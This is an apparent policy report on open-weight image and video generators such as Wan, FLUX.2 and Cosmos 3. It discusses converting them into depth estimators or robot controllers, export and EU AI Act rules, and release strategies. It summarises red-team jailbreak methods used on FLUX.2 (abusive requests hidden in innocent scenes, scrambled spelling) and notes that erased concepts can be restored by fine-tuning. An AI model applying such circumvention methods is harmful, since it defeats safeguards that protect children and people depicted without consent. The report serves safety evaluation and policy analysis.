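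This assessment relies on incidents from 2023 and earlier, and both generators and laws have changed since. But the main reason for the high marginal risk still applies. The image itself causes the harm, so a person with the weights needs only some photographs of the victim. Someone who wants to misuse a depth estimator also needs a drone or access to cameras, and can choose from several other depth estimators.

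The evidence on fraud is less clear. A criminal could use a generator to fake a video of a company director or a photograph of an identity card. The studies that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed cover fraudulent emails and cloned voices but not fraud with generated pictures or video. They also point out that email filters can catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. No comparable filter protects someone who answers a video call, so generators could add more to video fraud than to email fraud, but the review doesn't measure this.

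### Machine vision as a dual-use technology

Governments and armed forces were interested in machine vision long before image and video generators could do it. Kalluri and colleagues trace the field back to military work on identifying targets and gathering intelligence. They also examined papers from a leading computer vision conference between 1990 and 2020 and the patents that cited them. Among papers that had led to patents, the share cited in at least one surveillance patent rose from half for those published in the 1990s to 79 per cent for those published in the 2010s.

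The team read 100 papers and 100 patents closely and found that 90 per cent involved extracting data about people. That category is broad enough to include pictures of offices and roads. The team also identified surveillance patents by keyword search, and a patent doesn't show that anyone built the product. Even so, the study suggests that surveillance is a common application of vision research, and that a generator with these skills isn't unusual in being useful for it.

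The United States has tried to control one narrow kind of vision software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence to export certain programs to any country except Canada. The bureau, which handles export controls for the Commerce Department, can impose temporary controls on items that may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage.

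The rule covered software specially designed to train a neural network to analyse geospatial imagery, such as satellite pictures, and only if it did four things:

- let the user mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle or house, through a graphical interface
- standardise the scale, colour and rotation of those examples
- train the network to detect the object
- find the object in new imagery by matching its rotation pattern

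The law firm WSGR advised that software missing any one of these features probably fell outside the rule, but that separate programs that together had all four probably fell within it. Wan, a video generator, would have fallen outside the rule as released because it has no tool for marking objects in satellite pictures. GenCeption wouldn't have qualified either.

The government meant the control to be temporary while it sought agreement from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. The group didn't formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) therefore extended the control a second time, to 6 January 2023. Any further extension required a decision by a senior official and a published notice.

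The control seems to have lapsed on 6 January 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still lists the software, but gives that date as the day it would drop to the lowest category of control unless the government renewed or reclassified it. A third-party copy of the table, checked in June 2026, shows the same date and no amendment since January 2022. The table also includes an epoxy whose date passed in 2016, so being listed doesn't mean the software is still controlled. However, the government could have moved the software to another part of the control list.

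No replacement aimed at vision models appears to have followed. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the bureau as relatively inactive from early 2025 to mid-2026, though it has signalled more regulation. If a new rule, like the old one, were defined by the features of a single-purpose program, it would again miss a video generator that someone could download and convert to the same purpose.

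## What do developers and laws check before weights are released?

Before releasing a generator's weights, developers mostly test how good its pictures and videos are. Some also test whether it will make illegal images. NVIDIA also measured how well its Cosmos 3 models understand scenes and control robots, because it offers them for those purposes. The laws that might require such tests of other generators mostly classify models by how much computing was used to train them, and a conversion like GenCeption uses very little.

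### What the release documents cover

The table compares five open releases. "None reported" describes the developer's published tests and doesn't prove that the developer ran no others.

| Release | Stated uses | Safety tests | Tests of perception, physics or control | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | making and editing videos and images | none reported | finished videos graded for physical plausibility and object placement | Apache 2.0 |
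| FLUX.2 [dev] | generating, editing and combining images | sexual images of children, or of real people without consent | none reported | non-commercial |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | generating and editing images | same as FLUX.2 [dev] | none reported | Apache 2.0 |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | generating and editing images | outside evaluation | none reported | FLUX Kommunity License |
| Cosmos 3 | robotics, driving and smart spaces | red-teaming | all three | OpenMDW 1.1 |

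Black Forest Labs gives the fullest account of safety testing in its model card, which is reproduced in *FLUX.2 dev*, Unsloth's copy of the release. The company filtered sexual material out of the training data, then fine-tuned the model to resist abusive requests. Before release, outside evaluators tried about 2,800 prompts, some with uploaded photographs, on FLUX.2 [dev] and rival open models. Black Forest Labs approved the release based on the results.

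Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes similar tests of all five FLUX.2 models by Cinder, an outside testing company. The testers hid abusive requests in innocent scenes, scrambled their spelling, and asked the models to undress people or make them look younger. Human reviewers classified the pictures. The FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open models. The safety training had removed 77 to 98 per cent of the vulnerabilities found in earlier versions.

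This is a rare case of a developer trying to measure marginal risk before a release, since Cinder ran the same tests on models that people could already download. However, the published chart shows each model's failure rate only relative to that of the worst model, Hunyuan Image 3.0, so readers can't tell from it how often an abusive prompt succeeded.

The tests also didn't measure how well the safeguards survive fine-tuning. Black Forest Labs acknowledges this and expects its safeguards to be harder to remove than those of other models. OpenAI had run an equivalent test on gpt-oss by fine-tuning the model as an attacker would.

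Resistance to fine-tuning matters even more for FLUX 3 Image Klein, because one of its two versions is meant for fine-tuning. Black Forest Labs arranged for popular software to support LoRA training from the day of release, and a compressed version runs on graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory. In its announcement, the company ranks the model on image quality and speed. According to Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026), the company filtered the training data, gave the model safety training and had Cinder evaluate both versions. The article adds that Image Klein isn't robot-control software, but Ye and colleagues converted the video generator Wan into robot-control software.

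NVIDIA's technical report, *Cosmos 3* (2026), describes tests of physical plausibility, action prediction and task completion, including trials on real robots. The Cosmos 3 models include a part that answers questions about images and video. According to NVIDIA's *cosmos3-nano-reasoner*, this part can locate points in two or three dimensions and draw boxes around objects.

Most of these are performance tests, and high scores help NVIDIA promote the model. They show what Cosmos 3 can do but don't measure marginal risk. The model card, NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026), describes filtering abusive images, weapons instructions and unsafe robot movements out of the training data, followed by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for harmful behaviour, across robot actions, pictures, sound and reasoning. NVIDIA leaves it to users to add safeguards before they deploy the model.

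After release, outside researchers have done some of the missing checks on generators marketed as content tools. *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* (2026) tests Wan, HunyuanVideo, LTX-2 and other generators on robot video, using the official models with their default settings. This is a useful first measurement, but people had already downloaded the weights by then.

### Licences can forbid uses that the developer didn't test

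Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* bans military uses, biometric processing and surveillance, including research on surveillance. The bans also apply to fine-tuned versions. The same licence covers FLUX.2 [dev]. The company has renamed the licence, without material changes according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein]*.

Black Forest Labs restricts the use of FLUX.2 [dev] for surveillance and biometric processing, which usually involve analysing pictures of people rather than generating them. The restriction therefore applies to some uses of machine vision, although the model's published tests don't cover vision. This isn't evidence that the company knew of a particular ability, because lawyers often write such clauses broadly. A researcher may use the model for non-commercial work on depth estimation but can't use it, even unpaid, for a person-search system like those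 that others have built on diffusion models.

The licence also requires users to run content filters or check outputs by hand. Filters for unlawful pictures would let a depth map or segmentation mask through, because the picture itself is harmless.

A smaller model from the same family, FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, has no binding restrictions of this kind. Black Forest Labs' model card, *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, lists some high-risk decisions as out-of-scope uses but states that nothing in the card modifies the Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone who wants to avoid the ban on surveillance could start from this model. It is less capable than FLUX.2 [dev], but Marigold V2 shows that a klein model can become a good depth estimator.

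Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026), revised in August, bans military, surveillance and law-enforcement uses of all FLUX models and anything derived from them. It's unclear whether the policy binds someone who obtained the weights under the Apache licence and never used the company's services.

Black Forest Labs also has trouble finding out who has the weights. The official download page, *FLUX.2-dev*, requires users to accept the licence and share their contact details. Unsloth, which distributes AI models, has republished the same weights without this step, though the licence still applies to those copies. Black Forest Labs reserves the right to check whether known users have filters in place, but it can't check users it doesn't know about.

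NVIDIA's licence lets people modify Cosmos 3 and sell what they make with it. NVIDIA released a version tuned for robot control under the same licence in July 2026, according to its *Cosmos3 Edge Policy DROID* (2026).

### What EU law requires of an open generator

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is normally the organisation that develops a model and makes it available in the EU under its own name, whether or not the model is free.

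The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) summarises how the Commission decides which models count as general-purpose AI under the AI Act. A model generally qualifies if its training used more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

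The threshold is only an indication. According to *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, a model that only enlarges images or transcribes speech wouldn't count, however much computing it used. A model below the threshold can count if it performs a wide range of tasks competently. A generator's hidden abilities could therefore affect its legal status under the guidelines, but it's unclear whether abilities that appear only after fine-tuning would count.

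#### Does Wan cross the threshold?

A common estimate of training compute is

$$C\approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens processed. For a video generator, the tokens are the patches that enter the transformer. With 14 billion parameters, Wan would reach $10^{23}$ operations after about 1.2 trillion tokens. That is equivalent to about 36 million clips of the size used to train GenCeption.

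Alibaba trained Wan on billions of images and videos, so the large version probably crosses the threshold. The version with 1.3 billion parameters would need about 390 million clips to reach it. That version could fall below because many of the training items may have been small images, which contain far fewer tokens than a video.

#### What providers must disclose

According to the European Commission, providers' basic duties are to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

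A provider of a free and open-source model can be exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use, and must let people use, modify and share the model without payment. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required.

Wan's Apache licence meets the licence condition, but FLUX.2 [dev]'s licence doesn't because it forbids commercial use. Its ban on surveillance alone might not have disqualified it, since Freshfields notes that the guidelines allow proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights.

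These duties do little to uncover unadvertised capabilities. The information for companies that build on a model must cover its intended tasks, technical requirements and training data. Exempt open-source developers must also publish the model's capabilities and limitations. A developer who knew that a generator could estimate depth might have to mention it, but the basic duties don't require developers to look for such capabilities.

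The training summary could help researchers work out where an ability came from, though a general list of sources probably wouldn't show how many depth maps the data contained. For FLUX.2 [dev], the European Open Source AI Index found no list of data sources and no technical paper.

The date the duties start also depends on when a model was released. Wan 2.1 came out before 2 August 2025, so Alibaba has until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers of qualifying models released since August 2025, which could include FLUX.2 [dev] and Cosmos 3, have had to comply from the day of release. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

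Some developers try to stay outside these rules. Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo, for example, doesn't apply in the EU. Freshfields explains that if a company outside the EU builds such a model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company generally becomes the provider, because the original developer clearly excluded the EU.

#### When providers must test for serious risks

Providers must evaluate a model for serious risks only if it is a model with systemic risk. The guidelines define these as models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the presumption is wrong. Providers of models with systemic risk, including open-source ones, must run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they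 find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

A model of Wan's size would need about 120 trillion tokens to reach this threshold. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. But someone would first have to discover the relevant ability. Good depth estimation would probably not be enough, because the model would be compared with the most advanced models of any kind.

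### Does GenCeption count as a new model?

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model also becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to the guidelines, it does if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If they don't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ operations (about $3.3\times10^{22}$), or a third of $10^{25}$ for models with systemic risk.

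GenCeption's compute can be estimated from the published training set-up. Wang and colleagues used clips of 81 frames at 480 by 832 pixels. Wan's encoder keeps the first frame separate and compresses each following group of four into one, which leaves 21 latent frames. It also shrinks the height to 60 and the width to 104. The transformer then groups these positions into squares of two by two, so each clip contains

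$$21\times30\times52=32{,}760\ \text{tokens}.$$

The same calculation gives the 75,600 patches reported for Wan's larger clips. With 64 clips per step and 15,000 steps, the estimate is

$$C\approx 6\times(14\times10^9)\times64\times15{,}000\times32{,}760\approx2.6\times10^{21}.$$

This leaves out the work of comparing every token with every other token, which is considerable for video. For a clip with $n$ tokens and a transformer with $L$ layers of width $w$, training adds about $12\,L\,w\,n$ operations per token. Wan has 40 layers with a width of 5,120, so the extra cost is

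$$12\times40\times5{,}120\times32{,}760\approx8.1\times10^{10}.$$

The first estimate used $6N=8.4\times10^{10}$ operations per token. Including attention nearly doubles the total, to about $5.2\times10^{21}$ operations, which is still less than a sixth of the fallback limit. Wang and colleagues could have trained for about 97,000 steps before reaching that limit.

Using Wan's real training compute would almost certainly give the same answer. GenCeption processed 960,000 clips, counting repeats. That would exceed a third of Wan's original training only if Wan had processed fewer than 2.9 million clips of the same size, which is implausible given the size of its training data.

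A company that released GenCeption in the EU would therefore probably not count as the provider of a new general-purpose model, even though GenCeption can do several things that Wan's release documents don't mention. If GenCeption had crossed the limit, the company would have had to document only its changes and the new training data.

Smaller conversions are much further from the limit. A consumer graphics card performing $2\times10^{14}$ operations a second without interruption would perform $1.2\times10^{20}$ in a week, about the time it took to train Marigold V2. At that rate, the card would take more than five years to reach the fallback limit. Robot control is harder to assess. DreamZero was trained for 100,000 steps, but on different clips, so the number of steps isn't enough to tell whether it crossed the limit.

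Other parts of the AI Act regulate how people use a system, regardless of how much computing it took to build. Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* lists some of the banned practices, including some live biometric identification by police in public places and making intimate images of people without their consent. A police force that used a converted generator for banned identification would break the law even if the conversion took one afternoon. But these rules mainly constrain the people who build or use the finished system, and don't require the original generator's developer to check whether someone could convert it.

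### The Code of Practice and rules outside the EU

Providers can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter comes close to requiring evaluations that could reveal unadvertised abilities. Signatories must use strong elicitation methods and match what people trying to misuse the model could realistically achieve. The code also lists control of physical systems among the capabilities that can contribute to systemic risk. However, the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so it normally would not cover a generator trained with well below $10^{25}$ operations.

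California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a higher threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. Fine-tuning counts towards the total, but adding GenCeption's training to Wan's would barely raise it. Developers of models above the threshold must publish information about each new model, and the largest companies must also explain how they assess catastrophic risks. Those risks include help with making biological weapons and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. New York's RAISE Act, signed three months later, has the same threshold and is due to take effect in January 2027.

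A model with 14 billion parameters would need more than a quadrillion tokens to reach $10^{26}$ operations, so neither law is likely to apply to Wan or the FLUX models. A company that also develops a very large language model would have to follow these laws for that model, but wouldn't have to test its small video generator in the same way.

Another California law, the AI Transparency Act, requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to mark their output and offer a free tool for detecting it. A mark on a generated video helps viewers recognise a fake, but it doesn't help when someone uses the model to analyse real footage.

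China's rules also focus on content. Its 2023 rules for generative AI cover services that offer text, images, sound or video to the public. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata. The 2023 rules exempt research and development that doesn't serve the public. It is less clear how far they apply to a developer who only posts weights for download. Someone who runs a converted copy privately to analyse video offers no public service.

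## How should latent abilities count in a decision to release weights?

A developer decides whether to release a model's weights using the test methods available at the time. It can't withdraw the weights later, as people keep finding new ways to elicit abilities from the model. For example, when Alibaba released Wan 2.1 in February 2025, it couldn't have tested the method that Ye and colleagues used a year later to make the model control a robot.

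Hosting sites can take a model down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that drew on more than 100 experts, this is a real barrier to casual misusers (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). But motivated people can still get a copy stored or posted elsewhere, and developers can't make users install a corrected version.

### When is it worth waiting?

Irreversibility is a reason to delay a release only if the delay is likely to reveal something. Suppose releasing a generator would bring a benefit $B$, and there is a probability $p$ that it has a latent ability that would cause added harm $H$. Waiting and testing costs $D$, which includes the benefits lost in the meantime. If the ability exists, the tests find it with probability $q$, and the developer then withholds the model. Compared with releasing at once, waiting changes the expected outcome by

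$$p\,q\,(H-B)-D .$$

Waiting to run more tests helps only if the ability exists and the tests find it. The developer then prevents the harm, $H$, but gives up the benefit of release, $B$. If the chance that the ability exists, $p$, is 10 per cent and the chance that the tests would find it, $q$, is 50 per cent, then $H-B$ must be more than 20 times the loss from waiting, $D$, to justify the delay. Nobody knows these numbers for a real generator, and this calculation ignores false alarms. More testing doesn't always help, because $q$ stays low if the method that will bring out the ability doesn't exist yet.

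Better methods also improve the alternatives to a released model. People can do more with Wan 2.1 than they could in 2025, but newer downloadable controllers have overtaken the one built on it. An old model can therefore add less harm beyond what the alternatives allow, even as its own abilities grow. The added harm doesn't always shrink, however. Casper and colleagues report that modified open diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children.

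### Release unless someone shows added harm

In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, considered whether the government should restrict open weights. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advises against restrictions "at this time" and recommends that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and act on specific risks, while keeping the option of restricting some kinds of model later. Nextgov/FCW's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's reasoning that marginal risks and benefits would be extremely difficult to quantify even if performance were perfectly predictable.

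Companies made a more confident case in Microsoft's open letter of July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories include NVIDIA, Black Forest Labs and Runway, which all offer open-weight robot controllers. They argue that open weights strengthen competition, give customers control over their data and let many outsiders look for flaws, but they accept that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made a similar appeal to lawmakers in December, citing lower costs across industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

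Evidence about a latent ability tends to arrive after the weights have spread, so the NTIA's option to restrict models later would do little about copies that people already have. Like Wallace and colleagues, Bengio and colleagues worry that small added risks can build up over a series of releases.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent company not to sign the letter. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei agrees with much of the letter but doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where an attacker might weaponise a virus quickly while a vaccine campaign takes years. Surveillance may have a similar imbalance, because someone being tracked through cameras gains little from having the same software.

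### Test for the worst case and leave a margin

Bengio and colleagues write that developers should evaluate the risks of open models before release, with extra tests because users can fine-tune the models and remove their protections. Casper and colleagues call it a "capability overhang" when simple modifications greatly improve on a model's advertised abilities, and say that these overhangs are poorly understood in open models. They reviewed technical reports for six families of image and video generators, including Stable Diffusion, FLUX, Wan, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video. None of the reports mentioned releasing the model in stages or testing a modified version of it, though the developers may have done so without reporting it.

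A test today still can't include next year's methods. To allow for this, Davidson and colleagues proposed acting before a model reaches the dangerous level, but it is hard to know how much margin to leave. With enough training, almost any large generator could learn some perception task, so a rule that counted everything future users might achieve would block nearly every release. Casper and colleagues also point out that trying every possible modification would take far too much computing.

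A developer can set the margin by asking what harm a perfect version of the ability would make possible. The developer doesn't need to predict future scores if that harm is very small, but if it is serious, the distance between the current score and the dangerous level matters a great deal.

Anthropic wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biology and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Less capable models would be exempt, so a video generator might not be tested at all. Even if it were, it could pass without anyone checking its use for surveillance or robotics. Bengio and colleagues also note that unlawful surveillance gets less attention than some other risks in companies' own safety frameworks.

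Mandatory testing also needs a rule for models that fail. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls Anthropic's statement ambiguous because the statement supports open models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

### Regulate the harmful use

A law against a harmful use covers every copy of a model, including those that people downloaded before the law existed, and legislators can revise it as new abilities appear. This makes it the only one of these answers that works after a release. It suits machine vision particularly well, because a traffic planner and a stalker may need the same output. The signatories of the industry letter come close to this position when they ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", although they don't propose a particular law.

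Enforcement is the main difficulty. The law does not restrain a hostile army, and nobody can centrally monitor how people use downloaded weights. Bengio and colleagues also say it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies a model for a harmful purpose.

How much this matters depends on what else the user needs. A city that tracks people has to install cameras and buy equipment, which courts and journalists can investigate, while a person who analyses a few stolen recordings at home leaves much less evidence. Rules on use therefore protect better against mass surveillance than against a single stalker, and they don't remove the need for testing.

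### Release in stages

Thinking Machines Lab, which develops open-weight language models, proposes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that developers widen access only as evidence accumulates. It suggests starting with options such as a monitored API, fine-tuning on the developer's servers and access for vetted defenders. Before releasing its model Inkling, the company fine-tuned it to look for worst-case abilities and had four outside organisations test it. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes a tiered approach, and criticises treating openness as a goal in itself when nobody has shown how to achieve it safely.

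An ordinary API would be a poor first stage in releasing a generator, because prompts reveal only some of its abilities. Fine-tuning on the developer's servers would reveal more. Such a service might allow LoRA training like Marigold V2's, but a standard one probably wouldn't have allowed DreamZero, for which Ye and colleagues added new inputs and outputs to Wan and retrained every block.

A developer could also keep some of the network's layers on its own server while users run the rest. Casper and colleagues warn that this is especially slow for diffusion models, which need an exchange with the server at every denoising step, or about 50 exchanges for a normal Wan clip. Attackers might also be able to reconstruct the missing layers.

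A developer could release the weights of a small version first and watch what people do with it before deciding whether to release the large one. Wan shows why this could work. Researchers converted both its small and large versions into depth estimators, and the large one was more accurate. But some abilities may appear only in the large version, and releasing the small one would also be permanent.

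Staging a release takes time, too. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that each stage also gives more people a chance to misuse the model, and that the stages have to move quickly to stay relevant. Waiting a year might have revealed Wan's use in robotics, but another developer could have released a similar generator by then. To learn anything by waiting less time, developers would have to decide in advance what to look for and which results would stop the next stage.

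### Can developers remove an ability before release?

If developers could remove a dangerous ability and keep the rest, they would have much less reason to withhold weights. The best evidence that this is possible comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to exclude biology text that could help someone make a weapon.

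The filter flagged documents containing at least two words from a blocklist. One version removed everything flagged, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. Another used a small classifier during the last part of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the total compute.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as safeguards added after training could withstand. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, and the team found no defence that withstood fine-tuning combined with such prompts.

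#### Why depth is harder to filter

Text about dangerous viruses is a small part of a language model's training data, and a program can find much of it. Information about depth, by contrast, is present in almost any ordinary video, because near objects hide far ones and shift more when the camera moves. A developer could delete depth maps and segmentation masks, but the model would still learn about the layout of scenes from ordinary footage. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from training data that a filter has classified as harmless.

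The ability is also easy to restore. Rendering software can produce as many labelled depth maps as a user wants. GenCeption's conversion took 15,000 training steps, more than O'Brien and colleagues tested, although steps in such different set-ups aren't equivalent.

#### What concept erasure shows

Concept erasure methods try to make an image generator forget particular things, such as a celebrity or an artist's style, without retraining it from scratch. Many do this by changing the cross-attention layers that connect words to the picture. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports erasing 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds with minimal damage to the concepts it was meant to keep. Removal can therefore be fast and precise when the target is narrow.

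Broader targets are likely to be harder to erase. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) finds that precise erasure often damages related concepts, because some methods don't separate what is unique to the target from the visual structure it shares with other things. Its method reduces this damage by accounting for a set of concepts to keep. Depth is almost entirely shared structure, since every object in a picture is at some distance from the viewer.

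Two experiments described earlier suggest that generators use this structure. When Chen and colleagues changed Stable Diffusion's depth activations, the layout of the finished picture changed. Kneifl and colleagues often disrupted a video when they tried to reverse a ball's direction. Neither team tried to remove an ability, so it is still unknown how much removing one would reduce quality. A developer could measure this by suppressing depth information in a small generator, then checking both the quality of its videos and how well a fine-tuned copy estimates depth.

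Erasure also tends not to last. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) cites a finding that fine-tuning on a few examples can revive an erased concept. It describes the alternative, retraining on filtered data, as costly and often harmful to image quality. According to *VisualErase* (2026), some attacks recover the concept without using any text, which shows that a model can keep a visual ability after losing its connection to the words. Even if erasing the phrase "depth map" stopped people from prompting for one, they could still fine-tune the model to draw one.

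#### Robot control is easier to leave out

Robot recordings with motor commands are easy to identify, so a developer can exclude them from training. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes an alternative in which each labelled type of data trains its own small module, and deleting a module removes that ability while preserving the others. This could suit robot recordings, but depth has no separate set of videos to label.

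Leaving the action recordings out of training would weaken the ability but not eliminate it. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 controller still worked, though less well, when it started from a version of the model trained without them. Anyone with their own recordings could make up some of the difference.

### Open weights as a means of discovery

Much of what we know about generators' latent abilities comes from outsiders who had the weights. The probes of Stable Diffusion, its conversion into Marigold and the conversion of Wan into DreamZero all required access to the weights. This work helps developers of later generators know what to test for, but the published recipes also help people who want to misuse the models.

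Instead of releasing the weights, a developer could give selected researchers private access, which would provide some of the same knowledge with less risk. Bengio and colleagues list full access for auditors before release as one possible safeguard. But a programme that selected safety testers might have missed the Marigold and DreamZero teams, who wanted to build better depth estimators and robots.

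Licences can also restrict safety research. Black Forest Labs' non-commercial licence forbids research on surveillance, so a researcher who obeys it can't investigate one of the uses that most needs checking. An exception for safety testing would help. Casper and colleagues observe that some major developers of open models don't consistently offer legal protection for good-faith safety research.

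### Two cases

Suppose a new generator can be turned into the best downloadable depth estimator with a week of fine-tuning on one graphics card. A supporter of openness would release it because capable depth estimators are already free. A supporter of testing should agree after a test that costs a few hundred dollars. Even perfect depth maps would add little, since laser scanners and stereo cameras already measure distance, and laws on drones and surveillance would apply whichever estimator people used. A staged release would delay the benefits and probably reveal little, and removing the ability could degrade the generator's videos. The developer should release the weights and publish the depth results so that people know about the ability.

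Suppose another generator needs only half an hour of recordings to control a robot that completes nine out of ten unfamiliar household tasks, and no other downloadable model comes close. This is well beyond what Praxis-1 can do. Such a model could be very useful, for example to people who need help at home. But a perfect version could also handle dangerous materials for someone who lacks the skill, or operate a weapon without a radio link that an enemy could jam.

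The case for staging is much stronger here. The developer could offer the controller through its own servers while independent testers ran it on physical robots, including harmless versions of dangerous tasks. Network delays would make some robots less responsive, but companies could still learn whether the system was useful. Governments could use the time to consider rules for the machines and materials that a harmful user would need. If the testers found no serious added risk, the developer could release the weights.

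The answer would change if another company released an equally good controller, because holding back would then prevent little. But if each developer treats the last release as the new baseline, the least cautious company decides what everyone can download. Developers should therefore also judge the total risk, as Bengio and colleagues' warning about repeated small increases implies.

### What facts would make the sides agree?

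The sides agree on more than the public argument suggests. The signatories of the industry letter accept that releases are hard to reverse, Anthropic opposes a ban, and the NTIA did not rule out restrictions. They disagree mainly about what a developer should do when nobody knows whether an ability is dangerous.

Knowing how well tests at release predict what people achieve later would help. Researchers could test generators from 2024 and 2025 using only the methods known at the time, then compare the results with what people have since done with those generators. If the early results were close to the later ones, a small margin would be enough and testing need not delay releases much. If they fell far short, developers would have a stronger reason to stage the release of models whose abilities could cause serious harm.

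Better records of misuse would show whether people who want to do harm are limited by what their software can do. If investigators repeatedly found converted generators in cases where ordinary vision software had failed, that would be the evidence of added harm that supporters of openness ask for. Restricting generators would do little good if offenders mostly lacked cameras, machines or access to a victim. The records would also have to cover failed attempts, and private use would still be hard to detect.

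Successfully removing a dangerous ability from a generator could also help the sides agree. Developers could release the generator with less concern if it still made good videos and resisted months of attempts to restore the ability. But if removal always spoiled the videos, they would have to choose between withholding the model and accepting the risk.

Even then, some disagreement would remain. Bengio and colleagues note that weighing the benefits of openness against added risk depends partly on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Someone who mainly fears that a few companies will control AI may accept a risk that someone more worried about misuse would reject.
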